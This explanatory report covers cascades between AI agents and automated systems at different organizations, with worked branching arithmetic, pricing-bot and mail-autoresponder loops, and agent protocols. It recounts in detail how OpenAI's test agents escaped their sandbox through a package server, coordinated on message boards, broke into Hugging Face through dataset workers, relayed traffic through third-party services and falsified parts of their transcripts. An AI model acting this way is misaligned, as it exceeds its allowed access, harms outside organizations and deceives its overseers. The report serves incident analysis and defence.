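# Stopping cascades between AI agents and automated systems in different organizations

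## What a cross-organization cascade is, and why no one can switch it off alone

A cross-organization cascade is a chain in which one organization's automated action triggers automated actions at others, which trigger more. Ordinary programs can trigger one another this way through e-mail, price feeds and software updates. AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, can now be part of these chains too.

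In this invented example, a furniture maker's purchasing agent misreads a stock figure one morning. It mistakes 40 boxes of hinges for 40 single hinges and orders ten times the usual amount from a hardware supplier. The supplier's pricing bot raises prices when orders jump, so it adds 8 percent. Purchasing agents at a dozen other customers track that price, and several have instructions to stock up when it rises. Their orders push the price up again. Each order also starts a workflow at a logistics firm, which books trucks and, once its own trucks run out, sends requests to subcontractors' booking systems. At 10:20 an engineer at the furniture maker notices the mistake and ends the agent's run, but the other companies' systems keep raising the price and booking trucks.

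The furniture maker can see the agent's log and its own orders. It can end the run, revoke the agent's purchasing credential and ask the supplier to cancel the orders. It cannot see the other customers' orders, so the incident looks finished to its staff. Staff at the supplier see a surge of orders from paying customers. They could freeze the pricing bot or hold the orders, but nothing in their records links the surge to a misread number. The logistics firm could turn off its booking workflow, but that would let its customers down, and all it can see is an unusually high number of bookings that morning.

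### Agents, workflows and triggers

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, defines an AI agent by its loop, in which a language model plans a step, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. An automated workflow is a fixed program without this loop that runs by itself when an event occurs, such as a message, an upload or a price change. In the example, the purchasing software is an agent, while the pricing bot and the booking system are workflows. The event that starts an automated action is its trigger. An off switch is any way a party can stop an action, such as ending a run, revoking a credential or blocking a sender.

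Engineers can usually list in advance what will trigger a workflow. That is harder with an agent, because its next step depends on the text it has just read. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in closed environments. On ordinary versions of the tasks, the agents carried out a prohibited action in 0 to 5 percent of runs, depending on the model. When the agents instead took over a half-finished job in which an earlier agent had already proposed the prohibited action, and were told only to continue, they carried it out in 40 to 95 percent of runs. That was 5 to 45 percentage points more than when a user asked for the same harm outright. The experiment covers a single handover, with an artificial predecessor and one run per task and condition, and the researchers say they did not demonstrate a cascade that spreads by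 itself.

Chains made up only of agents are probably still uncommon. When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry representatives in mid-2026, they found that companies rarely connected agents to one another by design, and that customer-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. So for now, an agent in a cascade is likely to be directly connected to workflows.

### What does not count as a cascade?

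Engineers have long studied cascading failures in power grids. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) describes these as failures in which the malfunction of one component triggers unexpected behaviour in others. A cross-organization cascade can also pass through systems that are working as their owners intended, as the pricing bot in the example was.

An agent that breaks into one victim's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, crosses a boundary between organizations. The break-in becomes a cascade only if the victim's automated systems then trigger systems elsewhere.

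Many systems can also fail together because they share a cause. If a thousand companies install the same faulty update, their machines can all crash without any of them causing another to crash. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of how AI-related failures could spread, notes that systems with the same models, data or instructions can produce correlated errors without coordination. A useful test for telling a shared cause from a cascade is whether the second system would still have acted if the first had not. If it would, the remedy is to repair the shared cause, because cutting the connection between the systems would achieve nothing. The two patterns can mix, as when agents built on the same model all respond to a price rise in the same way and their orders then trigger more workflows.

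A chain inside a single firm may be just as fast and hard to understand, but one management has authority over every link and can, at least in principle, order everything shut off.

### Who holds an off switch?

Four kinds of party hold off switches in a typical chain. One company may fill several of these roles.

| Party | What it can stop | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, whose language model the agent calls | It can refuse the agent's requests or suspend the customer's account | Workflows that call no model, and agents that use another provider's model or a downloaded one |
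| Deployer, the organization that runs the agent | It can end the run, revoke credentials and delete jobs in its own queues | Orders, messages and files that other organizations have already accepted |
| Shared platform, through which many organizations' systems reach one another | It can suspend an account, impose a rate limit or quarantine an item | Copies that users have already downloaded, and traffic over e-mail or other platforms |
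| Receiving organization, whose system the action sets off | It can block the sender, turn off its workflow or hold actions for a person's approval | Every other recipient, through whom the chain can continue |

A rate limit caps the number of requests or actions allowed from an account, address or service in a given time. Quarantining an item means making it unavailable, without deleting it, while someone examines it.

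The deployer loses control of a cascade early, even though its agent started it and it seems the natural party to call. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share, and they identify two things that change at the boundary between organizations. The first is opacity, because each organization keeps its own logs, identity records and monitoring, and by default nobody can combine them. The second is irreversibility. Once an agent has committed its owner to a deal or sent data across the boundary, the owner cannot undo this alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or a court, all of which move at human or legal speed.

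Opacity also hinders attribution, which means finding out whose system performed an action. An organization that cannot tell where a request came from may block the wrong sender or block everyone. Even an organization with a working off switch and a fair idea of what is happening may wait for someone else to act, because it bears losses if it uses the switch. A supplier that freezes orders, for example, loses sales at once, while most of the benefit goes to firms further down the chain that it may never have heard of.

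### Why does the chain outlive the first agent?

Ending an agent's run prevents the agent from planning another step. It does not recall the steps already taken.

When the supplier's system accepts an order, it typically adds the order to a queue, which is a stored list of jobs, and confirms receipt. Another program processes the queue later, even if the agent that sent the order has since stopped. If a job fails, the program may retry it automatically. Revoking the agent's credential blocks new requests, but the supplier's system may not check the credential again for orders it has already accepted.

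Copies are harder to find. A plan in a shared document or an instruction in a message stays where the agent left it, and Wu and colleagues describe how a prohibited strategy can remain after the decision that introduced it and become input for another agent. Systems can also be connected without anyone having planned it. In the standard set-up of one widely available coding agent, the researchers started two containers (software compartments that engineers often treat as separate) and passed data from one to the other over a default network. If the first agent has also started helper agents, somebody has to find and end each helper's run separately.

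The workflows that the agent has already set off can also continue after it has gone. The pricing bot responds to orders that remain on the supplier's books, and other customers' agents respond to the price. By 10:20 the furniture maker's agent is no longer causing anything new, and the loop between the price and the orders can run without it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that one action by an AI may start failures that continue through existing dependencies after the AI is inactive. It also sensibly says that anyone who claims such a cascade is possible should specify the first action, how the cascade would spread and which barriers would have to fail.

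### The branching number

Whether a cascade grows or dies out depends mainly on its branching number, R, the average number of further automated actions that one action triggers. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives a simple formula, R = k × p, for agents that read one another's messages. Here k is the number of agents that read each message, and p is the probability that a reader both follows the message and passes it on. If 30 agents read a message and one in 20 follows it and passes it on, R is 1.5. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k is the number of agents minus one, so even a tiny p can bring R above 1. In Wu and colleagues' model, the number of onward contacts also depends on time. It is the rate at which an affected agent sends material out, multiplied by how long the agent stays affected. If the agent's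 owner stops it in half the time, R falls by half.

A first action leads on average to R actions in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and Rⁿ in generation n. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the first action, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). When R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

| R | Average actions in the tenth generation | Expected total | Share of parties that must stop all onward triggers |
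|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 10 | none |
| 1.5 | about 58 | no limit | more than 1/3 |
| 3 | about 59,000 | no limit | more than 2/3 |

Suppose that a share c of the parties, spread evenly through the network, stops every onward trigger. Each trigger then has a chance c of reaching a party that stops it, so R becomes R(1 − c). To bring that below 1, c must exceed 1 − 1/R, which gives the last column. The same formula gives the herd immunity threshold, the share of people who must be immune for an infection to die out.

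Filters that miss some triggers may not stop a cascade. If R is 3 and every party installs a filter that catches 60 percent of triggers, R is still 1.2 and the cascade keeps growing. Even after R falls below 1, the cascade continues for a while. If 1,000 actions are live when the filters bring R down to 0.9, about 9,000 more will follow on average before the cascade ends. If they bring R down to 0.5, about 1,000 more will follow.

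These are averages, and single chains can differ greatly from them. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, give the probability that an outbreak dies out by luck as 1/R for one initial case and 1/Rⁿ for n cases. In their model, a chain with an R of 1.5 dies out two times in three if it starts from one action, but only about 30 percent of the time if it starts from three. A string of harmless incidents is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, applies the 1/(1 − R) formula to agents that create further agents, and warns that an actual tree of agents can grow much larger than its expected size.

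### When the simple arithmetic fails

The formulas treat each trigger as independent of the others, so *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* limits them to the early phase of spread. Agents that share a model tend to respond alike, which removes the variation that might otherwise slow a chain down. They may also share a defect. In Wang's example, if a shared defect occurs with some probability and always causes a catastrophe, the overall risk cannot fall below that probability, however careful each agent is otherwise. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) models cascades among language-model agents and notes that these cascades cannot grow forever, because the number of agents and their capacity to communicate are finite.

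The assumption that matters most for brakes is even mixing, the idea that every party has about as many connections as every other, but real networks have hubs. Take 1,000 systems, of which 990 have 3 connections each and 10 have 300 each, and let every connection pass an action on with a probability of 1 percent. Chains reach each hub far more often than each of the other systems, and hubs send them on to far more places. R therefore depends on the average of the squared number of connections divided by the average number, which is about 152, so R is 1.5. Using only the average number of connections, about 6, would give an R of 0.06 and wrongly suggest that chains die out quickly. Brakes placed at random would have to cover more than a third of all systems to stop the chain, while brakes at the ten hubs, 1 percent of the systems, would bring R down to 0.03 at most.

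Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, found the same pattern in simulated epidemics. Their model lets a node catch the infection repeatedly, which suits workflows that run again at each new event. In a network where nodes had roughly the same number of connections, making about 38 percent of them immune at random ended the epidemic. In a very large network with hubs, random immunization worked only if it covered nearly every node, but starting with the best-connected nodes ended the epidemic once about 16 percent were immune.

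That is the argument for putting brakes at shared platforms such as code hosts, package registries and exchanges. It holds only if a platform can tell a cascade's traffic from ordinary traffic, and in the hinge example each order looked normal.

### Three questions for every case

Nobody in the cases that follow knew R while the chain was running. Three practical questions do much of the same work:

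1. Who could see the chain? One organization may have seen enough links to recognize a cascade, or each may have seen only its own part.
2. Who could stop it? A party needs an off switch that reaches the actions still live, the authority to use it, and a willingness to bear the cost.
3. How much time was there? At an R of 1.5 the number of live actions doubles in under two generations. If a generation takes a day, there is time to telephone the other firms. If it takes a minute, half an hour spent looking for the right telephone number is 30 generations, enough on paper for one action to become about 190,000.

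## Pricing bots and mail autoresponders: loops between two strangers' programs

The smallest cascade between organizations involves two programs that keep triggering each other. Such loops existed long before AI agents, and they are simple enough that we can work out exactly what would have stopped them.

### A book for 23 million dollars

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, says he first thought this was a joke, then kept reloading the page until he worked out the rule behind the prices.

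The two sellers called themselves profnath and bordeebook. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explained that Amazon let outside sellers set their prices with algorithms that track rivals' prices. Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's price changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Eisen guessed that Profnath had a copy and wanted to charge slightly less than any other seller. He suspected that Bordeebook had no copy and meant to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit. Either pricing rule is reasonable as long as the other seller's price doesn't change.

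Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, an increase of almost 27 percent. After n rounds, a price of $100 became $100 × 1.2684ⁿ.

| Rounds | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | about $1,080 |
| 20 | about $11,600 |
| 30 | about $125,000 |
| 40 | about $1.35 million |
| 50 | about $14.6 million |
| 52 | about $23.4 million |

At one round a day, the price would have taken seven and a half weeks to climb from $100 to its peak. The rule fits Eisen's figures well. Early on he saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds give almost exactly $23,698,655.93, its peak on April 18. If the two factors had multiplied to less than 1, the same loop would have pushed the price towards zero.

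Each price change triggered just one other, so the branching number was 1 and the number of live actions never grew, although the size of each action did. A rate limit would not have helped, because two price changes a day is unremarkable.

### Who could have stopped the price loop?

Either seller could have stopped the loop alone. Bordeebook's program could have required a person's approval for any price more than three times the book's price a month earlier. Starting from $100, that check would have blocked the fifth round, and profnath's price would have settled just below bordeebook's. The same check in profnath's program would have worked equally well. Eisen remarks that neither program seemed to have a sanity check on its prices. Amazon, as the shared platform, could also have removed the listings or set a price ceiling.

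A change at profnath ended the loop. On April 19 its price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath. Bordeebook's program apparently kept following its old rule, this time downwards. For the fix to last, profnath must also have changed or suspended its own rule, because with both rules still running its next price would have been $134.74 and the climb would have started again.

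The chain was unusually easy to see. Both prices were on a public page, and an outsider with no access to either company's records could work out the whole mechanism in a few days. But Eisen had no way to stop it and little reason to look for one, since he was enjoying watching it. The sellers could have stopped it, but they evidently weren't checking their prices for weeks. Customers gave them little reason to check, because hardly anyone complains about a million-dollar price on a book they can simply decide not to buy.

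### How e-mail keeps autoresponders apart

E-mail has had the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose Maria writes to Tom, who works at another company, and then leaves for two weeks with her out-of-office program on. Tom is away too, so his program answers her message, her program answers that reply, and so on. At one reply a minute, about 20,000 messages would be waiting when they got back.

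*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) sets out rules to prevent this. Engineers know it as RFC 3834, after its number in the series that includes internet standards. It also covers a worse fault called "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one incoming message causes several outgoing ones, each of which triggers the fault again. The branching number is then above 1, so the traffic multiplies.

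The first rule is that an automatic reply should carry the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" in its header, a block of lines that mail programs mostly hide from the reader. Mail that a program sends on a schedule, without answering anything, gets the value "auto-generated" instead. A person's mail doesn't need the line, though it may carry the value "no".

The second rule is that programs should not automatically respond to any message whose Auto-Submitted line has a value other than "no". If Maria's and Tom's programs both follow these two rules, Tom's program sends one labelled reply and Maria's program does not answer it.

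The third rule concerns the return address, which is where delivery failures are sent and can differ from the "From" line that the recipient sees. An autoresponder may leave the return address empty on its own replies, and no autoresponder may answer mail that has an empty one. Out-of-office programs should reply only to the return address, never to the address in the "From" line. The reply's own "From" line should give an address where anyone who receives it by mistake can ask for a correction.

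The fourth rule is that an out-of-office program should not send the same response to the same sender more than once in several days, and Moore recommends seven days as the default. The program therefore has to keep a list of the people it has answered. Moore also recommends that a responder write to at most one address for each message it receives, which keeps the branching number from rising above 1.

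These rules differ in how much they depend on the other program. Suppose Maria's program follows all of them and Tom's follows none. Tom's program answers her message without a label, so hers replies, with a label and an empty return address. Tom's program ignores both and writes to the "From" address. This message has no label either, but Maria's program doesn't reply because Tom is already on its list. The exchange ends after four messages, and only because of the repeat limit.

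| Rule | Does it end the loop if the other program ignores the standard? |
|---|---|
| Label, and no answers to labelled mail | No, because the other program neither adds the label nor checks for it |
| Empty return address | Only if the other program happens to send its replies to the return address |
| One reply per sender in seven days | Yes, as long as the sender's address stays the same |

These rules work without a central authority. Each program applies them by checking the incoming message and its own list. It needs no information about who runs the other program, and the operators do not have to contact each other. The rules therefore avoid the attribution problem that makes longer cascades so hard to stop.

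### What a hop count catches

Mail servers have a separate defence against forwarding loops. If two mailboxes forward everything to each other, a single message can circle between them. Each server that handles the message adds a line to its header, so a server can count these lines and refuse the message once there are too many. This hop count also works without any central authority.

The count does not catch a loop between two autoresponders. Each automatic reply is a new message with a new header, so its count restarts from zero. For the count to work across replies, every responder would have to copy the count from the message it was answering and add one.

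Under RFC 3834, an automatic reply should include the identifier of the message that caused it, in the header lines that mail programs use to group conversations. This gives e-mail a rudimentary chain identifier, though it was designed for sorting mail rather than for stopping it.

### Where the mail rules fail

A standard like this has no effect on programmers who haven't read it. In his commentary *RFC 3834*, the French engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2007) joked that an intern who had not read the standard wrote most autoresponders, and that this is why people who post to a mailing list get out-of-office notes from strangers. He was not reporting a measurement, but mailing list users will recognize the complaint. Some programs do add the label but get it wrong. Moore mentions widely used mail software that marked failure reports as "auto-generated" when they should have been "auto-replied".

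Forged addresses are a harder problem. An attacker can write to many autoresponders in a victim's name, and all their replies will go to the victim. Each autoresponder may send only one reply, so a repeat limit at each one does little to protect the victim. Moore says that his measures limit the damage from attacks but cannot entirely prevent it. The repeat limit also fails against a program that uses a new sender address for every message, since each address looks like a new correspondent.

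The seven-day rule covers out-of-office notes and similar notices. It does not cover what Moore calls service responders, such as a program that sends out files on request, because they are meant to answer every time. If such a program asks for replies that will go to another program, the standard requires it to prevent loops but leaves the method to its programmer. AI agents are closer to service responders than to out-of-office programs, because their owners usually want them to answer, including when another agent is asking.

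### Two AI agents told to answer each other

RFC 3834 also excludes instant messaging, where researchers set up a loop between two AI agents in February 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents e-mail accounts, lasting memory, control of a computer's command line and access to a server on Discord, a chat service. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

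The idea for the loop experiment came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and promptly used an off switch to take one down. The owner had not realized that a person was prompting the agents every few messages.

The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. They used two agents called Ash and Flux, both running on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two had the same owner, so the loop did not cross an organizational boundary, but the person giving the instructions was somebody else. There were four attempts:

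1. The researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
2. Ash was to write the time of each check into a file and also watch that file for changes. It started two background programs that had no stopping condition, and reported that the set-up was complete.
3. Ash was to compare notes with Flux. Flux took its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and posted its source code publicly for comparison. Ash described the mistake correctly but did nothing about it. After about six minutes Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the exchange.
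4. The researcher told both agents to answer each message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. This produced the loop.

During the fourth attempt, the agents went beyond their instructions and designed a procedure for coordinating their work. Flux also set up a cron job (a scheduled task) to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

Published accounts of the loop's length disagree. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* reported that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words in which language models process text. It also said that the owner had stepped in. The revised version reports that the loop lasted about one hour on February 8, after which the agents stopped their own cron jobs. The revised figure is more reliable because the team had by then checked its case studies against the session logs. The revision omits the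 token count, so the cost is uncertain, but at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, even 60,000 tokens would cost 18 cents, too little for an owner to notice on a bill.

The agents stopped by themselves, which profnath's and bordeebook's programs could not do. But this was one run of a loop that the researchers started deliberately to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. The second attempt is in some ways more worrying than the fourth, because a background program with no stopping condition keeps running even after the conversation that created it ends by itself.

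In another part of the study, a researcher said that Ash had violated his privacy and put pressure on it. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who addressed it. The software had no mute function that would have let Ash leave the exchange, so every new message triggered a new run, whatever Ash had written before. An out-of-office program avoids this problem because ordinary code applies its repeat limit before any reply is written.

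Other work suggests that the problem is not limited to these agents. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and others that found circular exchanges across seven software frameworks for running several agents together. They also cite 2025 work by Zhang and others, who used prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an agent reads) to cause endless loops of actions and succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

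### Do agent protocols carry loop markers?

An agent meant to answer other agents cannot adopt the rule against answering automatic mail. It could still use a label on automated messages to apply stricter limits, a hop count to refuse requests from far down a chain, or a chain identifier to recognize work that had already passed through it. These measures can work across organizations only if the common message formats carry that information.

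Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents use to send one another messages and tasks. Google published it in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts it, says more than 150 organizations now support it. Google Cloud's *Message* reference page, whose fields match A2A's, lists identifiers for the message, its context and its task, along with the sender's role, the content, and open slots for metadata and extensions. None of these fields is a hop count or a label marking the message as automatically generated.

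The role and context identifier fields resemble markers of this kind but serve other purposes. The role indicates which side of the exchange a message comes from. HexDocs' *A2A.Message*, the documentation of a software library for A2A, lists only two possible values for it, "user" and "agent". When one agent calls another, the caller takes the role of user, just as a person would. The context identifier links the messages of one conversation, and the receiving server defines it. If that server's agent then calls a third company's agent, the third company's server defines its own context, and nothing in the field connects the two.

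The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, through which agents reach tools and data, comes closer to providing a chain identifier. Its July 28 revision documents how to pass along trace context, a small set of data that engineers use to follow one request through many programs. The main item, traceparent, contains an identifier that stays the same at every step. The proposal behind this change, SEP-414, specifies the names and formats of these items when a program passes them on. Some software already passed on trace context before the proposal.

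Trace context could help people reconstruct a cascade if every organization passed the identifier on and compared logs afterwards. It would not stop a cascade by itself, because a company can replace an incoming identifier with a new one, and an identifier has no effect on a program that does not check it.

The identifier of a single request is a poor substitute. Under the same MCP revision, if the connection breaks while a client is waiting for a response, the client must resend the request with a new identifier. A server that checks only that identifier will treat the repeat as new work.

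A2A's metadata slot could carry a hop count if enough developers agreed on one. Each agent would copy the number from the message that triggered it, add one, and refuse to act above a limit. With a limit of ten, a loop between two agents would end after ten steps. The limit does much less for a chain that branches. If each action triggers three more, a limit of ten still allows about 88,600 actions, and even a limit of five allows 364. A hop count also works only when programs send each other messages. Profnath's and bordeebook's programs never did, because each read the other's price off a web page.

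## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other organizations. Hugging Face could see the break-in but could not end the agents' runs. OpenAI could, but did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, nine days after it began.

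The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to obtain a hidden code by exploiting a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck on these looked for other ways to pass. They got onto the internet through the package server, an internal service that supplied them with software, and guessed that Hugging Face held useful material about the test.

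Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later visited OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The agents had worked out the hidden codes within hours, but they expected the scorer to reject any code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how codes were obtained, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

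### From the first alert to the disclosure

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. Wijk and colleagues found the sudden stop on July 12.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity. On-call staff advise that the test run need not be stopped. |
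| July 5 | After a crash, OpenAI finds that agents control its package server and takes the server offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a rebuilt server. |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face system discloses internal data to an agent for the first time. |
| July 11, 16:07 | An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face machine. |
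| July 12, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons. |
| July 13, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action takes place. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were behind it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. |
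| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the ExploitGym runs. |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies find the connection. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident. |

OpenAI could have stopped the ExploitGym run on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. Its responders had traced the alert to the run and knew that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff advised against stopping the run. Perhaps strange network activity seemed normal in a test of hacking skills.

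Eight days later, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package server, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, repaired the flaw that had given them control and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that the board existed or what it meant, and the tests resumed after about two days. By July 8 the agents had a new board. The repair had closed one route but had not changed the model behind most of the agents, which had practised finding such routes. OpenAI notes that this model had been in training while the old board and its internet access existed.

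The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about 57.5 hours, from the first disclosure of data to the last recorded action. The alert of July 19 came 5 days and 22 hours after that last action. OpenAI started stopping runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, about eight and a half days after the first disclosure.

June 27 and July 11 were Saturdays, and July 5 and July 19 were Sundays. OpenAI does not connect its delays with the weekend. Hugging Face says the intruder spread through its systems over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

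### Other organizations' machines

The agents got into Hugging Face through an ordinary automated workflow. When a user uploads a dataset, programs called dataset workers process it without anyone at Hugging Face looking at it first. The agents uploaded datasets that made the workers disclose internal data and, later, run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI, the agents' code ran on 41 of these workers. The agents also installed a small program there that checked for new commands every five seconds.

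The agents set off a second workflow at Hugging Face on July 13 by proposing a change to its source code. The proposal automatically started a program of the kind developers use to test changes. The proposed change never became part of a release.

The agents relayed requests through other companies' services. The main relay was a container that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider, to host a public hacking test similar to ExploitGym. The agents took control of the container, but not of Modal's own platform, and sent requests to Hugging Face from there. They also passed requests through a web testing service and a website screenshot service, and stored files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

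These detours made attribution harder, because requests from the container did not come from OpenAI's addresses. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with a control channel that moved automatically between public services, so blocking a single sender would have achieved little. However, Wijk and colleagues found at least one clue to the source. On July 10, some agents contacted Hugging Face directly from an OpenAI server and were rejected as bots.

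### How many agents took part

According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and together posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

The researchers derived these figures from two datasets. The first was 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand items that the researchers could not sort. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. To check whether any agents were missing from the transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant traffic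 on the board.

Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the sorting. About 5 percent of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The agents had also falsified parts of their own records. About 7 percent of the transcripts contain commands that differ from the ones the agent ran, although the cases the researchers found were small tests. The counts also leave out anything the agents exchanged away from the main board. They are good enough to show the scale of the attack, but could plausibly be off by 50 agents in either direction.

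OpenAI decided which dates the researchers could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their text. It paid them no fee but gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models. Their work did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, so OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew and decided on June 27 and July 19.

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13, but this total doesn't show how many agents were involved. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks the count down by day. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677 actions, an average of about 160 every half hour.

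### What each company could see and stop

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, the message board and the network logs of its test environment. It could end runs, cut the environment off from the network or withdraw the model. It had no control over the programs and stolen credentials that the agents were using at Hugging Face.

Even within one company, shutting everything down took days. OpenAI started stopping ExploitGym runs on July 19, reported all work with the model's family shut down by July 23, and stopped all training and use of the model itself on July 25. On July 29 it found one more version from the same family and shut that down too.

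Hugging Face could see uploads, the behaviour of its workers and the use of its credentials, but not the message board where hundreds of agents were dividing up the work. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face staff as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one.

Modal could presumably see unusual traffic from one customer's container and could shut the container down, but such traffic is to be expected from a container that hosts hacking tests. Organization 1 had even less evidence of a problem, because the agents used a valid login that somebody had exposed on the internet, and their uploads probably looked like the account owner's. Organization 1 could have suspended the account if anyone had told it why it should.

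### How Hugging Face ended the break-in

Hugging Face says it found the intruder using a language model that sorts security signals and looks for connections between them. According to noze's summary of the company's later timeline, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had raised their priority or put them together. Both accounts can be true if the model connected the signals late.

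Hugging Face then took steps that a receiving organization can take on its own, without knowing who runs the agents. It closed the paths through which uploaded datasets had run code, removed the agents' programs, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. On July 13 it cut off the remaining agents and asked Modal to lock them out of the rented container. It also recovered some of the agents' logs from that container and later used them to reconstruct most of the attack.

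The agents kept running after the lockout ended their access. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that received an error, attributed it to maintenance or overload, and decided to wait for the service to recover. Another considered creating a new access token for a different service after its old one expired. A third reported on the board that its Hugging Face token was now invalid.

When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The agents that carried out the attack had been running with OpenAI's equivalent filters turned off.

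By the end of July 13, Hugging Face was safe from these agents, but it still did not know who ran them. In its disclosure three days later, it could say only that the intruder might be using either a hosted model with its restrictions bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download.

### Two halves of the evidence

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on July 17, but OpenAI was asking questions as a worried customer and had no reason yet to suspect its own agents.

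The companies connected the break-in to OpenAI on July 20. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and told Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail of the story is that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for a fix that Hugging Face had already made.

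Once the two companies shared their findings, attribution took less than a day. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server's name in its records. If Hugging Face had noticed it before July 17, a different question in that day's conversation might have saved three days. Neither company had a routine for asking that question, and the hotlines that AI companies have opened since are meant to provide one.

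### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

In August, OpenAI set out new rules for responding to its own agents. The rules centre on monitors that read an agent's written reasoning along with its actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment.

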